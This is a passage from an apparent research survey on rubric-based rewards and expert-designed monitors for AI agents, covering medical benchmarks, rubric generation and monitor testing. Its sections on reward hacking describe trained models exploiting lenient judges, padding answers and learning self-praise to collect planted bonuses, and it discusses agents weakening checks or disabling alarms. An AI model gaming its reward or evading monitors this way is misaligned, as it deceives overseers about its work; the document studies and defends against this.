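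Borgohain and Mariathas also found that differences in how strict the physicians were accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, so replacing a few harsh graders would hardly help. Missing context or ambiguous wording more than doubled the odds that physicians would disagree, while real medical uncertainty had no effect. Adding the missing facts should therefore make labels a little more consistent, although these problems explained only about 3% of the variation.

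HealthBench's successor, HealthBench Professional, covers work that clinicians do. OpenAI selected its 525 tasks from 15,079 conversations with clinicians and favoured the hard ones. About a third came from doctors who were looking for weaknesses. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*, answers from doctors with unlimited time and web access scored 43.7, and OpenAI's clinical version of GPT-5.4 scored 59.0. The article notes that OpenAI both built the test and ran its own models on it. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) says that the company uses both benchmarks, that physicians have now reviewed more than 700,000 example answers, and that their feedback is turned into new criteria.

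HealthBench Professional also subtracts points for answers longer than 2,000 characters. In *MDIA*, Cruz and Rey-Blanco (2026) cut their medical system's average answer from 4,383 to 2,789 characters. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, the score rose by 1.1 points, but the length penalty shrank by about 4.7 points, so the shorter answers seem to have lost about 3.6 points on the criteria. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, the score fell by 1.9 points. A length penalty discourages padding, but it can also lead a system to leave out things that the physicians wanted.

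### From rule-based rewards to Rubrics as Rewards

OpenAI had already used written criteria as a reward in 2024, to teach models when and how to refuse requests. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Tong Mu and colleagues broke the desired behaviour into simple statements about an answer, such as that it contains an apology or judges the user. A language model estimated whether each statement was true, and a small linear model turned these estimates into a score. They added this score to the output of an ordinary reward model for helpfulness. They could change the refusal policy by editing the rules instead of collecting new human preferences, but the same rules applied to every request of a given type.

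In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had language models write a separate rubric of 7 to 20 criteria for each of about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions, using a reference answer as a guide. The models labelled each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with GPT-4o-mini judging its answers.

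"Rubrics as Rewards" tested two ways of calculating the reward: a weighted sum of the scores on each criterion, and a single rating from 1 to 10 by a judge that read the whole rubric. The single rating worked better overall. Compared with training on ratings from a judge without a rubric, it gave relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on a multiple-choice science test. Using one generic list of criteria for every question did worse than using criteria written for each question.

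In a smaller experiment, Gunjal and colleagues trained on 3,500 HealthBench conversations, for which they had the physicians' rubrics, and tested on 1,000 others:

| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Rating without a rubric | 23.9% |
| Rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by physicians | 34.8% |
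| Rubric written by a model from a reference answer | 35.9% |

The model-written rubrics matched the physicians' only when the model was given a good answer. Expertise still mattered, but an expert could supply it by answering the question, which many experts find easier than writing criteria. Without such an answer, models are poor at choosing what a rubric should check. In *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), people and models wrote rubrics from the instructions alone, and judges picked the better of two answers 27 percentage points more often with the human rubrics.

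In *Rubrics as Rewards*, removing all the pitfall criteria left the score unchanged, at 37.2%. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that the models that wrote the rubrics couldn't predict which mistakes would matter. GPT-4o-mini also graded answers both in training and on the HealthBench test, so some of the gain on HealthBench, though not on the multiple-choice test, may have come from learning what GPT-4o-mini scores highly.

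### How models exploit rubrics

A later study from the same company, Scale AI, suggests that both concerns were justified. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained models with either GPT-4o-mini or a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B. At regular intervals, three leading models from different companies graded the same answers with the same rubrics. The researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge had newly begun to count as met, and calculated what share of this new credit all three outside judges rejected:

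| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of training with GPT-4o-mini, most of the apparent progress was false. The medical model's HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

The judges made three kinds of mistakes, about equally often. They gave full credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, accepted claims that the answer only implied, or accepted text on the right topic that didn't make the required point. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but in nearly the same proportions. A team can prevent many mistakes of the first kind by splitting criteria, so that "warns against ibuprofen and explains the risk of bleeding" becomes two criteria.

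The second problem lay in the rubrics, and a better judge didn't solve it. After medical training with GPT-OSS-120B, the three outside judges preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% of prompts when they didn't. Training raised completeness by 1.07 points on a seven-point scale, but lowered conciseness by 2.91 and factual correctness by 0.85.

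The likely reason is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 8.6% rewarded accuracy or the absence of a fault. Models had generated these rubrics, but 76.1% of the weight in the physicians' HealthBench rubrics also rewarded presence. Experts can list what a good answer contains much more easily than all the ways it could go wrong. The criteria in *ClinConsensus* show the same imbalance. The physicians met only 10 of 30, and a model that met all 30 would have to say far more than a physician normally does.

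Mahmoud and colleagues ran each setting only once, and they found only a correlation between the weights and the worse answers. The outside judges were also models, so they may miss some of the same flaws as the training judges.

### Detecting the start of reward hacking

The most direct test is to have a stronger judge regrade some answers during training and check whether the gap between its scores and the training judge's grows. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) does this every 20 steps on questions unlike those in training. It also tracks how many criteria the training judge marks as met but the stronger judge does not.

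Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal for when to stop training that needs no outside judge. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then compared how likely it was to write those answers with and without the rubric. The difference between the two probabilities shrinks as the model learns what the rubric rewards. It tracked the outside judges' scores closely, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97, and stopped shrinking at around the time those scores peaked. The training judge's score kept rising, so it did not show when to stop.

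In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted known flaws in the reward so that they could tell when hacking began. In each of eight training runs, they added a bonus of 0.5 for one irrelevant feature, such as certain words or the model's praise of its own answer. The model learned to exploit the bonus in six runs. The self-praise bonus was one of the most harmful. The model's HealthBench score was 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without a bonus and 36.1 after training with the self-praise bonus.

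In the medical runs, the model began exploiting blessing phrases at about step 68 and self-praise at about step 460. It found features sooner when they already tended to appear in good answers, probably because training was rewarding them along with the good answers. It is therefore risky to leave a judge with a preference for harmless-looking habits of good writers.

Wang and colleagues tested whether AI agents could tell from the training logs when the hacking began, without knowing about the bonus. Their best agent compared early outputs with late ones and narrowed down when they had changed. Across the six runs, its estimates missed the reference ranges by a total of only 11 steps. Monitors that looked at each step separately failed to detect the hacking in three runs. Self-praise in a single answer may look like a matter of style, and the problem is visible only when such answers become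 more common over time.

### Rubrics that change during training

A fixed rubric can stop being useful as the model changes. *EvoRubrics* (2026) points out that the rubric may be too strict early in training, giving every attempt a similarly low score, so the model gets little guidance. Later, most attempts may meet every criterion, and the remaining differences go unrewarded. Several methods therefore update the rubric during training, although *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) notes that most rubrics stay fixed.

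*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) creates new criteria by comparing two answers to the same question. In its example, a user asks how to test for carbon dioxide, and the rubric's only criterion is that the answer mentions limewater turning milky. Two answers mention this and get full marks, but one adds an irrelevant fact about how the milky substance dissolves in acid. A language model can compare the answers and turn this difference into a criterion against unnecessary detail. The method is much like the repertory grid, except that a model does the comparing.

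DR Tulu, a research agent that Rulin Shao, Akari Asai and colleagues introduced in 2025, learned from rubrics that evolved in a similar way. Training added criteria based on what the agent found in its searches and on comparisons between its current answers, and removed criteria that no longer separated good answers from bad ones. *ARCO* (2026) extends the idea to agents that take many steps. It trains the judge on the same trajectories as the agent so that the judge can keep up with new kinds of failure. At first, the agent learns only from whether it completed the task, which gives the judge time to learn before its scores count.

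*EvoRubric* (2026) measured the effect of updating rubrics during training. Averaged over three training runs per setting, Qwen3-8B scored 38.89 on HealthBench with fixed rubrics written by a model, 41.83 with fixed rubrics written by experts, and 44.64 with expert rubrics that were updated. Using experts' rubrics instead of a model's added 2.9 points, and updating them added another 2.8. But HealthBench also grades answers with rubrics, so these scores don't show whether a judge without a rubric would prefer the answers, which is the test that Mahmoud and colleagues' models failed.

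Evolving rubrics also bring back criteria drift, because each new criterion comes from the model's current answers. A team could add criteria automatically but have experts approve them in batches, and let only experts change the vetoes.

Two other methods are meant to make a rubric harder to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* leaves out a random selection of criteria at each training step, so the target keeps changing. *RubricArmor* (2026) looks for defects in the rubric and repairs them before training.

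### Teaching a robot a missing feature

Sometimes nobody can put the missing criterion into words. Andreea Bobu and colleagues worked on this problem with robots in *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2021). Suppose a robot arm carries a cup of coffee over a laptop, and a person pushes the arm aside. If the robot's reward includes the cup's angle and its height above the table but nothing about laptops, no change to the weights on those two features can properly explain the push.

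Bobu and colleagues had people teach the robot the missing feature first, instead of demonstrating the whole task so that it could learn a new reward from scratch. The person moves the arm from a place where the feature is strong, directly above the laptop, to one where it is weak, well off to the side. The feature should decrease along this path, so any two points can be compared, with the earlier one ranked higher. A single movement with 10 recorded points therefore gives 45 comparisons. A neural network learns a feature that fits these comparisons, and the robot then learns from the person's corrections how much weight to give it.

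The researchers reported that this took less data than learning the whole reward from demonstrations, and that the resulting reward worked better in new situations. It probably took less data because each movement shows only one feature, while a demonstration mixes that feature with everything else the person cares about.

Something similar might work for AI agents. The engineer could rank six versions of a backup repair from most to least "shallow", which would give 15 comparisons of that one quality without a definition of it. Ordinary preference labels instead record which repair is better overall. For the ranking to work, though, the engineer has to know which quality is missing, and someone has to produce versions that differ in little else.

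### Inverse reward design

All of these methods treat the current reward as what the designer wants. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Smitha Milli and colleagues, treats it as evidence of what the designer wants. A designer chooses a reward that produces good behaviour in the situations they have in mind, so it may be weak evidence of what they want in other situations.

In the paper's example, a designer writes a reward for a robot that crosses grass and dirt to reach a target. The robot later has to work in a place with lava, which the designer never considered. A robot that took the reward literally might walk straight through. Inverse reward design uses Bayes' rule to estimate what the designer really wants:

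P(true reward | stated reward) ∝ P(stated reward | true reward) × P(true reward)

The middle term is the probability that a designer with a given true reward would have written the stated one. It is high if the stated reward leads to behaviour that scores well under the true reward in the situations the designer had in mind. Since those situations contained no lava, a designer who thought lava was harmless and one who thought it was disastrous would have been equally likely to write the stated reward. The stated reward therefore gives no information about lava, and the robot should remain as uncertain about it as before.

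Suppose a shortcut through lava would save 5 points, and the robot initially assigns a 10% probability that lava deducts 100 points and a 90% probability that it has no effect on the score. The expected value of the shortcut is 5 − 0.1 × 100 = −5, so the robot should avoid the lava. If the designer's original examples had included lava, its omission from the reward would have been evidence that it was harmless.

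The same reasoning applies to a rubric. Physicians who write criteria after reading ordinary answers may have no rule against a page of loosely related facts because they have never seen such an answer, so the missing rule doesn't mean that they would approve of one. The original experiments used small simulated worlds, and the full calculation would be impractical for a language model because it requires working out how the model would behave under many possible rewards. But a team can keep the answers the experts read before writing each criterion. When the model starts to produce answers unlike any of those, the team can stop trusting the score and ask the experts to look again.

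## When expert-designed features beat learned ones

A team can build a monitor or reward model from the few features its experts named, or let a program find its own features in the labelled cases. Learned features can capture things that no expert mentioned. But the program needs enough labels to separate real patterns from coincidences, and experts' labels are scarce.

### How many labels learned features need

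Suppose a team uses two regressions to predict the systems engineer's ratings of trajectories. One uses 5 cues from the interviews and explains 40% of the variation in the ratings (R² = 0.40). The other uses 30 features that a program extracted from the logs, and its R² is 0.60.

The second regression may only look better. Adding a feature never lowers R², even if the feature is a column of random numbers. With 60 labels, 30 random columns would give an average R² of 30/59, or about 0.51. Adjusted R² corrects for this:

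adjusted R² = 1 − (1 − R²)(n − 1)/(n − k − 1)

Here *n* is the number of labels and *k* the number of features. For the learned features and 60 labels, the result is 1 − 0.4 × 59/29 = 0.19. With 600 labels and the same R² values, the order reverses:

| | R² | Adjusted R², 60 labels | Adjusted R², 600 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 expert cues | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| 30 learned features | 0.60 | 0.19 | 0.58 |

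The expert cues and the learned features are level at 81 labels. But the last column assumes that the learned features still reach an R² of 0.60 with 600 labels. If the fit with 60 labels was mostly luck, R² will drop as more labels are added, and the expert cues may stay ahead.

Even adjusted R² overstates how well the team's model will predict new cases, because it estimates how well the best possible weights would do, and the team has only the weights it fitted. Stein's formula, which estimates how well the fitted weights will do on new cases, gives 0.27 for the expert cues with 60 labels and −0.71 for the learned features. A negative value means that predicting the average rating every time would be more accurate than using the model.

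For rare behaviour, the number of bad examples matters more than the total, so a project with hundreds of labelled examples may still have too few bad ones to learn from.

This arithmetic understates how well language models can do with few labels, because they learn most of their features from other text before they see any of the team's labels. That is probably why a few hundred expert labels were enough to improve Google's larger ads model. The arithmetic applies more directly when a program has to learn its features from the labelled cases alone.

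Medical imaging datasets are often small. In *Do It Like the Doctor*, Smith, Zhang and MacLellan had only 62 three-second ultrasound videos for building a system that detects a collapsed lung. They asked two doctors to think aloud while diagnosing 12 videos and extracted about a dozen concepts. Both doctors relied on the pleural line, where the lung meets the chest wall, and on whether it moved. One always found the line by first locating a rib or muscle, and the other didn't, so the team could treat that step as a personal habit. They propose a design based on these features but don't measure how much the features would improve accuracy.

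### Equal weights

If experts choose the features, the team may not need to learn the weights either. Robyn Dawes made this argument in 1979 in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*. An "improper" model puts every cue on the same scale, points it in the right direction and adds the cues up. Dawes compared such models with human judges and with regressions tested on new cases. The figures are correlations with the true outcome:

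| What they predicted | People | Average judge | Equal weights | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate students' grades | 90 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later ratings of graduate students by their teachers | 111 | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Whether patients were psychotic or neurotic | 861 | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.46 |

Equal weights beat regression weights in the two small samples and lost to them in the large one, as one would expect. A regression on 90 people fits its weights partly to chance, and equal weights avoid that error. They lose little accuracy when every cue is useful and the cues tend to agree. Someone still has to supply a good list of cues and know whether each one raises or lowers the prediction, which experts do well.

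### One feature in place of years of practice

Sometimes a single feature is enough. Hatcheries need to separate male and female chicks on their first day, when they differ in a tiny structure that varies a lot between chicks. Professional sexers learn through long practice with corrections, and can sort about 1,000 chicks an hour with over 98% accuracy. People often cite them as experts who can't say how they do it.

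In *Sexing Day-Old Chicks* (1987), the psychologists Irving Biederman and Margaret Shiffrar worked with a very experienced sexer to identify where to look for a structure that usually bulges in males and is flat or concave in females. Novices judged 18 photographs before and after brief instructions about this one contrast, and their accuracy rose from 60.5% to 84%. The correlation between how difficult novices and professionals found each photograph rose from 0.21 to 0.82.

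Judging a photograph is easier than handling a live chick in half a second, so the instructions didn't turn novices into professionals, but they did replace a lot of learning from examples. The engineer's file order could be a feature of this kind, hard to find but easy to state and then check.

### RubricBench

A language model can also write criteria without learning from any experts' labels, just by reading the request. RubricBench, from March 2026, tests how good such criteria are. It has 1,147 requests, each with two answers and a record of which answer people preferred. Two annotators wrote yes-or-no criteria for each request without seeing the answers, and a senior reviewer merged their lists. Zhang and colleagues then had LLM judges choose between the answers with no rubric, with a rubric the judge had written, and with the human one. The table gives the percentage of correct choices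 for four of the judges:

| Judge | No rubric | Judge's own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2 | 46.7 | 73.4 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 82.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 |

The gap between the last two columns is about 27 points for most judges. Extra computing didn't close it. GPT-4o-mini did slightly worse with 32 sampled rubrics than with four. Gemini 3 Flash, by contrast, reached 75.4% with just two randomly chosen human criteria per request.

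The human criteria often concerned an assumption behind the request. One user asked for code to convert every possible database query from one language to another, which isn't feasible. The human rubric required the answer to admit this. The model's rubric required particular software libraries, so the judge rejected the honest answer and accepted one that falsely claimed to handle everything. A developer's rubric for the backup repair could fail in the same way if it listed the steps of a good repair but left out whether the check still worked.

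Some of the gap comes from how Zhang and colleagues chose the pairs. They favoured pairs in which the worse answer was better formatted, more confident in tone or at least 1.5 times as long as the better one. They also favoured complex requests and cases where judge models had reasoned badly. Two of the judges in the table score below 50% without a rubric, which is worse than chance, so the selection favoured pairs that mislead such judges. The pairs weren't similarly selected to mislead people using the human rubrics.

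*Support Vector Rubrics* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, as a judge. With its own rubrics, the model scored 59.0% on RubricBench but averaged 78.5% on three broader benchmarks of more ordinary pairs. Perfect rubrics could have raised that average by at most 21.5 points, so a 27-point gap is impossible there. The model averaged 87.0% on those benchmarks without any rubric, so its own rubrics lowered its score.

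The gap between human and model-written rubrics also looks smaller in medicine. *From Cases to Criteria* (Deng, Huang and Zhao, 2026) used the same models to write rubrics and judge answers on both RubricBench and HealthBench. Human rubrics beat those the models wrote from the request alone by 28 points on RubricBench and 16 on HealthBench. The comparison is rough, because the HealthBench measure counts a tie as a failure and a model wrote its bad answers by following criteria for unrelated questions.

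Newer models have narrowed the gap somewhat. In the same paper, the shortfall on RubricBench was 30 points for rubrics written by Qwen3.5-flash, 28 for Qwen3.7-flash and 20 for Qwen3.8-flash. Sun and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 scored 60.3% with its own rubrics, about 23 points below GPT-OSS-120B with the human-written ones. The strongest models now available may do better than any of these. Still, it seems worth having people write the criteria for hard cases, which make up much of a monitor's work.

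Human rubrics can also help models write better rubrics. In *RubricRAG*, Dhole (2026) compared rubrics written by a small model, Qwen3-14B, with physicians' rubrics from HealthBench. In one conversation, a woman is in labour at a rural health post that can't perform surgery. The model's criteria mentioned warning signs and urgent transfer, but the physicians' also covered what to do while waiting, such as raising the hips if the umbilical cord comes out first. When the model was shown physicians' rubrics for similar questions, the rank correlation between scores from its rubrics and scores from the physicians' rubrics rose from 0.43 to 0.55, but the model also wrote more redundant criteria.

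Generated rubrics may be safer for monitoring than for training. In *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer*, Skalnes (2026) altered answers to raise or lower their scores on either an expert rubric or a generated one. Changes that lowered the score on one rubric also lowered it on the other, but improvements on one did not reliably carry over. A generated rubric might therefore detect when an agent's work gets worse, but training on it might push the agent towards things that experts don't value.

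### Forum AI's source-quality judge

Forum AI's study of October 2026 tested criteria that came from interviews. The company builds automated judges from experts' standards, and its first application was news reporting by AI systems. Goldfarb and colleagues describe the process:

1. Interviewers show senior experts real AI answers and ask about the cues, comparisons and counterfactuals behind their verdicts. The company has done several hundred hours of such interviews across its fields.
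2. A small internal group turns the transcripts into written standards and revises them until outside experts can apply them consistently.
3. A largely separate group of experts uses the standards to label a gold set.
4. Engineers adjust an automated judge until it agrees with the gold set. The standards stay fixed during this step, so nobody can rewrite them to suit the judge.

The source-quality standards sort each cited source into one of six types, such as scholarly, journalistic or commercial, and flag state-controlled outlets. For neutrality, the experts settled on a flowchart whose first step is to classify the user's question. For example, if a user asks for the case for one side, arguing that side counts as neutral.

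Goldfarb and colleagues measured agreement between two experts with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like Cohen's kappa, corrects for chance. They measured the judge against the final expert labels with F1, which does not, so the two columns aren't directly comparable:

| Standard | Two experts (alpha) | Judge and experts (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Type of source | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| State control | 0.69 | 0.97 |
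| Neutrality | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Direction of political lean | 0.65 | 0.79 |

The last alpha was just below the company's minimum of 0.67. These are good results for a subject people disagree about so much.

The study also compared the expert-guided source-quality judge with two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, which had to devise their own rubrics. The agents got a short description of the task and some example answers with their citations, and could revise their work once. The judge agreed with the experts on which sources were bad at a kappa of 0.79, compared with 0.03 for Claude Code and 0.30 for Codex. It was also better at ranking sources from best to worst, with a rank correlation of 0.76, compared with 0.27 for Claude Code and 0.59 for Codex.

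This comparison is weaker evidence about expertise than it looks from the numbers. The experts' standards defined a bad source as one that was commercial, informal, state-controlled or outside its field of competence. The agents never saw those standards and had no gold labels from which to infer the definition, so they were partly being marked on whether they could guess a company's definitions. Goldfarb and colleagues suggest that expert judgement contains tacit distinctions that are hard to infer from descriptions and examples. But the successful judge's standards were written down, so much of the missing knowledge was relational, in Collins's terms, and one page of text might have supplied it.

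A fairer test would give one agent the written standards and another only the gold labels, then compare both with the full process. The company says it plans to investigate what each kind of expert input contributes. Until then, the study is good evidence that a team should tell its judge what the experts mean by "bad", but it does little to show that several hundred hours of interviews are the best way to find out.

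### What written criteria miss

CreativePreferences, which Spangher and colleagues released in October 2026, instead measures the part of people's choices that the researchers could not explain with any criteria they found. It covers 2.8 million texts and 317 million judgements in coding, mathematics, law, academic research, journalism, fiction and humour. The judgements are real decisions, such as which papers a conference accepted and which stories readers voted for.

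For each of 42 prediction tasks, Spangher and colleagues trained three models, each with access to everything the previous one had:

- The first uses only checks that a program can run, such as whether a code change breaks any tests.
- The second adds criteria that an LLM judge scores, such as whether every step in a proof has a justification.
- The third also reads the text itself and learns directly from people's choices.

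The improvement from the second model to the third is the articulability gap, the accuracy lost by relying on written criteria. Accuracy here means AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen winner above a randomly chosen loser, so guessing gives 0.5. For votes on stories in a Reddit writing forum, the second model reached 0.665 and the third 0.792. The written criteria therefore captured (0.665 − 0.5) / (0.792 − 0.5), or 57%, of the third model's improvement over guessing.

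On average, criteria captured at least 85% of the predictable preference in coding, mathematics, journalism and law, and between 61% and 85% in humour, fiction and peer review. Individual tasks varied more, and the criteria missed 28% in some coding tasks. Programs could check little of what makes a joke popular, but an LLM judge with criteria such as "misdirection/reveal" surprisingly captured about 85% of the predictable preference for jokes on Reddit.

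### Is the gap real?

For the Reddit stories, missing criteria probably explain little of this gap. Going from 8 criteria to 144 raised the second model's AUC from 0.607 to 0.665, and the researchers estimated that further searching would raise it only to 0.668. They based this estimate on a method that ecologists use to count unseen species. If nearly every criterion in a new round of searching has turned up before, few remain to be found.

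Better prompts, stronger judges and more flexible ways of combining the scores didn't close the gap either. Controlling for about 70 spurious patterns that the third model might have exploited lowered its AUC on the story task by only 0.05, which left it well ahead. The gap was no larger for texts that could have been in the underlying language model's original training data, so memorisation is unlikely to explain it.

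These checks are thorough, but no expert in any of the fields wrote a rubric for the study. The criteria came from language models or from a collection of 53,413 criteria that people had published online. RubricBench suggests that criteria written for a particular case can be far better than generic ones, so some of the gap may reflect knowledge that a good interviewer could have drawn out of an expert. Spangher and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

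### Expert choices and crowd votes

The study's most useful finding for a monitoring team may be that experts' selections were easier to put into words than crowds' votes. In peer review, criteria captured 64% of what the full model could predict about prizes, 61% for acceptances and 58% for citations. The contrast was much larger in fiction, where lists of the best stories chosen by editors or judges showed no gap between the criteria and the full model, compared with a gap of 43% for readers' votes. The gap also tended to grow with the number of people involved in each decision (a correlation of 0.46 across 28 tasks), which fits Collins's idea of collective tacit knowledge. A panel of five engineers who discuss their labels is more like an editorial board than a crowd, so its standards may be fairly easy to write down.

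Relying on written criteria seems to lose some of what people want. When the second and third models picked different papers as the most cited, the third model was right 4.4 times as often as the second. For papers that a conference highlighted, the ratio was only 1.3.

Spangher and colleagues then had language models write 18 responses to each of many prompts and used both models to rank them alongside human responses. The full model's top-ranked response fell, on average, at about the 70th percentile by the written criteria, while the criteria model's top-ranked response reached only about the 60th percentile in the full model's ranking. Choosing by the written criteria therefore lost more of the unwritten preference than choosing by the full model lost on the criteria. This asymmetry is partly built in, because the full model's inputs include the criteria scores, which are the criteria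 model's only inputs. The researchers didn't ask people which of the generated texts they preferred, and they left an actual training run for later. Still, the result is consistent with that of Mahmoud and colleagues, who trained a model on rubrics and found that judges without the rubric preferred the untrained model.

### Why misconduct may be different

Two annotators looked at texts that the full model rated much higher than the criteria did, and often described the texts as clear, surprising or novel. Those qualities matter in a story but have little to do with whether an agent disabled an alarm. Much misconduct also breaks an existing written rule, such as one requiring a second person to approve a change.

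The full model also had thousands of labeled examples for most tasks and hundreds of thousands for some. A team that has found 50 weakened checks can't train anything comparable. And the Reddit users weren't writing their stories to get past the model, whereas an agent under training pressure may in effect learn to produce whatever the monitor accepts.

Some judgements about agents could still have a large gap. Deciding when a clever workaround becomes cheating depends on a team's shared standards, much as peer review does. A team can measure its gap by training one model on criteria scores and another on the trajectories, with the same labels, and comparing them on held-out cases. With few labels, however, the model trained on trajectories will be poor, so a small gap may only mean that it hasn't learned much.

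### The bitter lesson

The best-known argument for learned features is *The Bitter Lesson*, a 2019 essay by Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning. Sutton argues that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that use more and more computing have beaten methods that build in human knowledge. Chess programs won by searching enormous numbers of positions instead of imitating grandmasters, and Go, speech recognition and computer vision followed the same pattern. He says that building in expert knowledge helps at first and satisfies the researcher, but progress then stalls, and the work can hinder methods that would improve with more computing.

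Several results in this field support Sutton's argument. Models of psychologists predicted diagnoses better than the psychologists did, rules that GPT-4o inferred from tutors' replies worked better than rules from interviews, and the gap on RubricBench is shrinking. If a team spends a year perfecting hand-built features, the next year's model may well not need them.

But the rules of chess define winning, so a program can generate as much feedback as its computing power allows. For a monitor, the experts' judgement defines success. More computing power will help a model apply that judgement but won't enable it to work out where a particular company draws the line between a workaround and a violation. Expert criteria that state the goal are therefore easier to defend against Sutton's argument than expert features that specify how to recognise it.

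Expert-designed features also have practical advantages. Learning from data requires examples, and nobody has a large set of examples of agents sabotaging nuclear safety systems. A company that blocks an agent's action, or reports an incident to a regulator, may have to explain why, and "the change was approved from its author's own account" is a better explanation than a score of 0.93. A learned monitor may also rely on the writing style of last year's agent, while a rule about who approved a change will hold for any agent. Expert rules can go out of date too, but this is easier to notice because people can read them. Sutton's lesson is about decades of research, so it doesn't conflict with a team using expert features when it has only 60 labels.

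### Combining the two

A concept bottleneck model is a learned model that bases its predictions on the experts' terms. A neural network first estimates a set of concepts that people have chosen, and a second stage makes the final prediction from those estimates alone. Pang Wei Koh and colleagues popularised the name in 2020 in *Concept Bottleneck Models*. On knee x-rays, for instance, the concepts include bone spurs and narrowing of the joint, and the model predicts how severe the arthritis is. Such models did about as well as ordinary networks on the x-rays and slightly worse at identifying birds. A doctor who sees that the model has wrongly reported a bone spur can correct that value, which changes the prediction.

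For the backup repair, the concepts could be whether the agent opened the check first, whether it ran an independent test, and whether the user had authorised the edit. A language model would estimate each one from the log, and a small formula fitted to the engineer's verdicts would combine the estimates. If the monitor flags a harmless trajectory, the reviewer can see whether the language model got a concept wrong or the formula weighted the concepts badly.

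The experts have to label the concepts as well as the verdicts, at least for some cases. The bottleneck also discards anything their concepts leave out. And if both stages train together, the concept estimates can carry other information that helps the final prediction, so the estimate for "independent test" no longer measures exactly that concept.

Support Vector Rubrics, by Sun and colleagues, keeps the criteria in words but learns which ones to use and how much each should count. A language model compares pairs of answers and proposes criteria that separate the preferred answer from the rejected one. A small network learns the weights and which criteria suit which requests. The method then proposes more criteria for the pairs it still gets wrong or only just gets right. It uses six criteria to judge each new pair.

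Trained on 36,591 pairs, it scored 82.8% on RubricBench, close to the 83.1% for human rubrics. Asking "what makes a good response?" instead of what separates two responses lowered the score by 9.3 points, and giving the six criteria equal weights lowered it by 18.5. Dawes's argument for equal weights seems not to apply here because his cues came from people who knew the field, while a language model proposed these criteria, and because tens of thousands of examples are enough to estimate weights well.

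One reason for caution is that the training pairs came from HelpSteer3, a public dataset that is also one of RubricBench's sources. The researchers removed overlapping text, but the method could still have learned the habits of that dataset's annotators. The method also did worse than human rubrics on safety (83.8% against 92.5%), where bad examples are rarest and a monitor matters most.

The learned and human rubrics scored nearly the same but often got different pairs right. Each alone was correct on about 13% of pairs, and both failed on only 3.7%. In one case, a student asked for help polishing a personal statement. The learned criteria favored a neat list of suggestions, while the human rubric required a revision. A monitoring team could run an expert rubric alongside a learned classifier and send experts the cases where the two disagree. Some of these cases will show that the classifier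 relies on a spurious pattern, and others will give the experts a criterion they hadn't thought to write.

### Conditions that favour each side

Most projects will meet some conditions from each column, which is a reason to start with expert features and add learned ones as labels accumulate.

| | Favours expert-designed features | Favours learned features |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | A few dozen, or very few bad examples | Thousands, with many bad examples |
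| What experts can describe | A sign that others can check, such as who approved a change | A quality they recognise but can't break down |
| Whose standard it is | A written policy or a small panel | The combined choices of many people |
| Variety of the labelled cases | One or two agents, so accidental patterns are likely | Many agents and tasks |
| New cases | Often unlike the old ones | Much like the old ones |
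| Need for reasons | Someone must justify each flag | Only overall accuracy matters |
| Cost of a missing feature | Low, because other checks would catch the problem | High, because experts are known to overlook things |

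## Testing the monitor before relying on it

A monitor should pass three tests before anyone relies on it:

1. Experts who didn't write the criteria apply them to the same cases and mostly agree.
2. The monitor agrees with those experts on cases it has never seen.
3. The monitor works on real traffic, where almost everything is harmless.

If the monitor and an expert disagree about whether a repair had an "independent test", the monitor may be wrong, or experts may understand the phrase differently. The order of the tests matters because the first one shows which explanation is more likely.

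### Whether other experts can apply the criteria

People who write criteria together share an understanding that they may not have written down, so Goldfarb and colleagues test their standards on experts who didn't help write them. These experts label cases without seeing each other's labels. The cases include extra examples of rare categories, because otherwise the experts would have little chance to disagree about them.

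Experts can agree closely even when judging complicated work. In *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (Dücker, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), two bankers checked the spreadsheets and presentations that AI agents produced for 24 investment-banking tasks. The bankers gave the same answer on 92.1% of 2,464 yes-or-no criteria. About two-thirds of the criteria were met, so chance alone would have produced about 55% agreement. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.82.

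The team also has to decide what the experts see. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) gave three experts the same information as its LLM judge, so that missing evidence couldn't explain any disagreement. This is a fair test of the judge's reasoning. But experts who read only the judge's summary will miss whatever it leaves out, so some cases should go to experts who can open everything.

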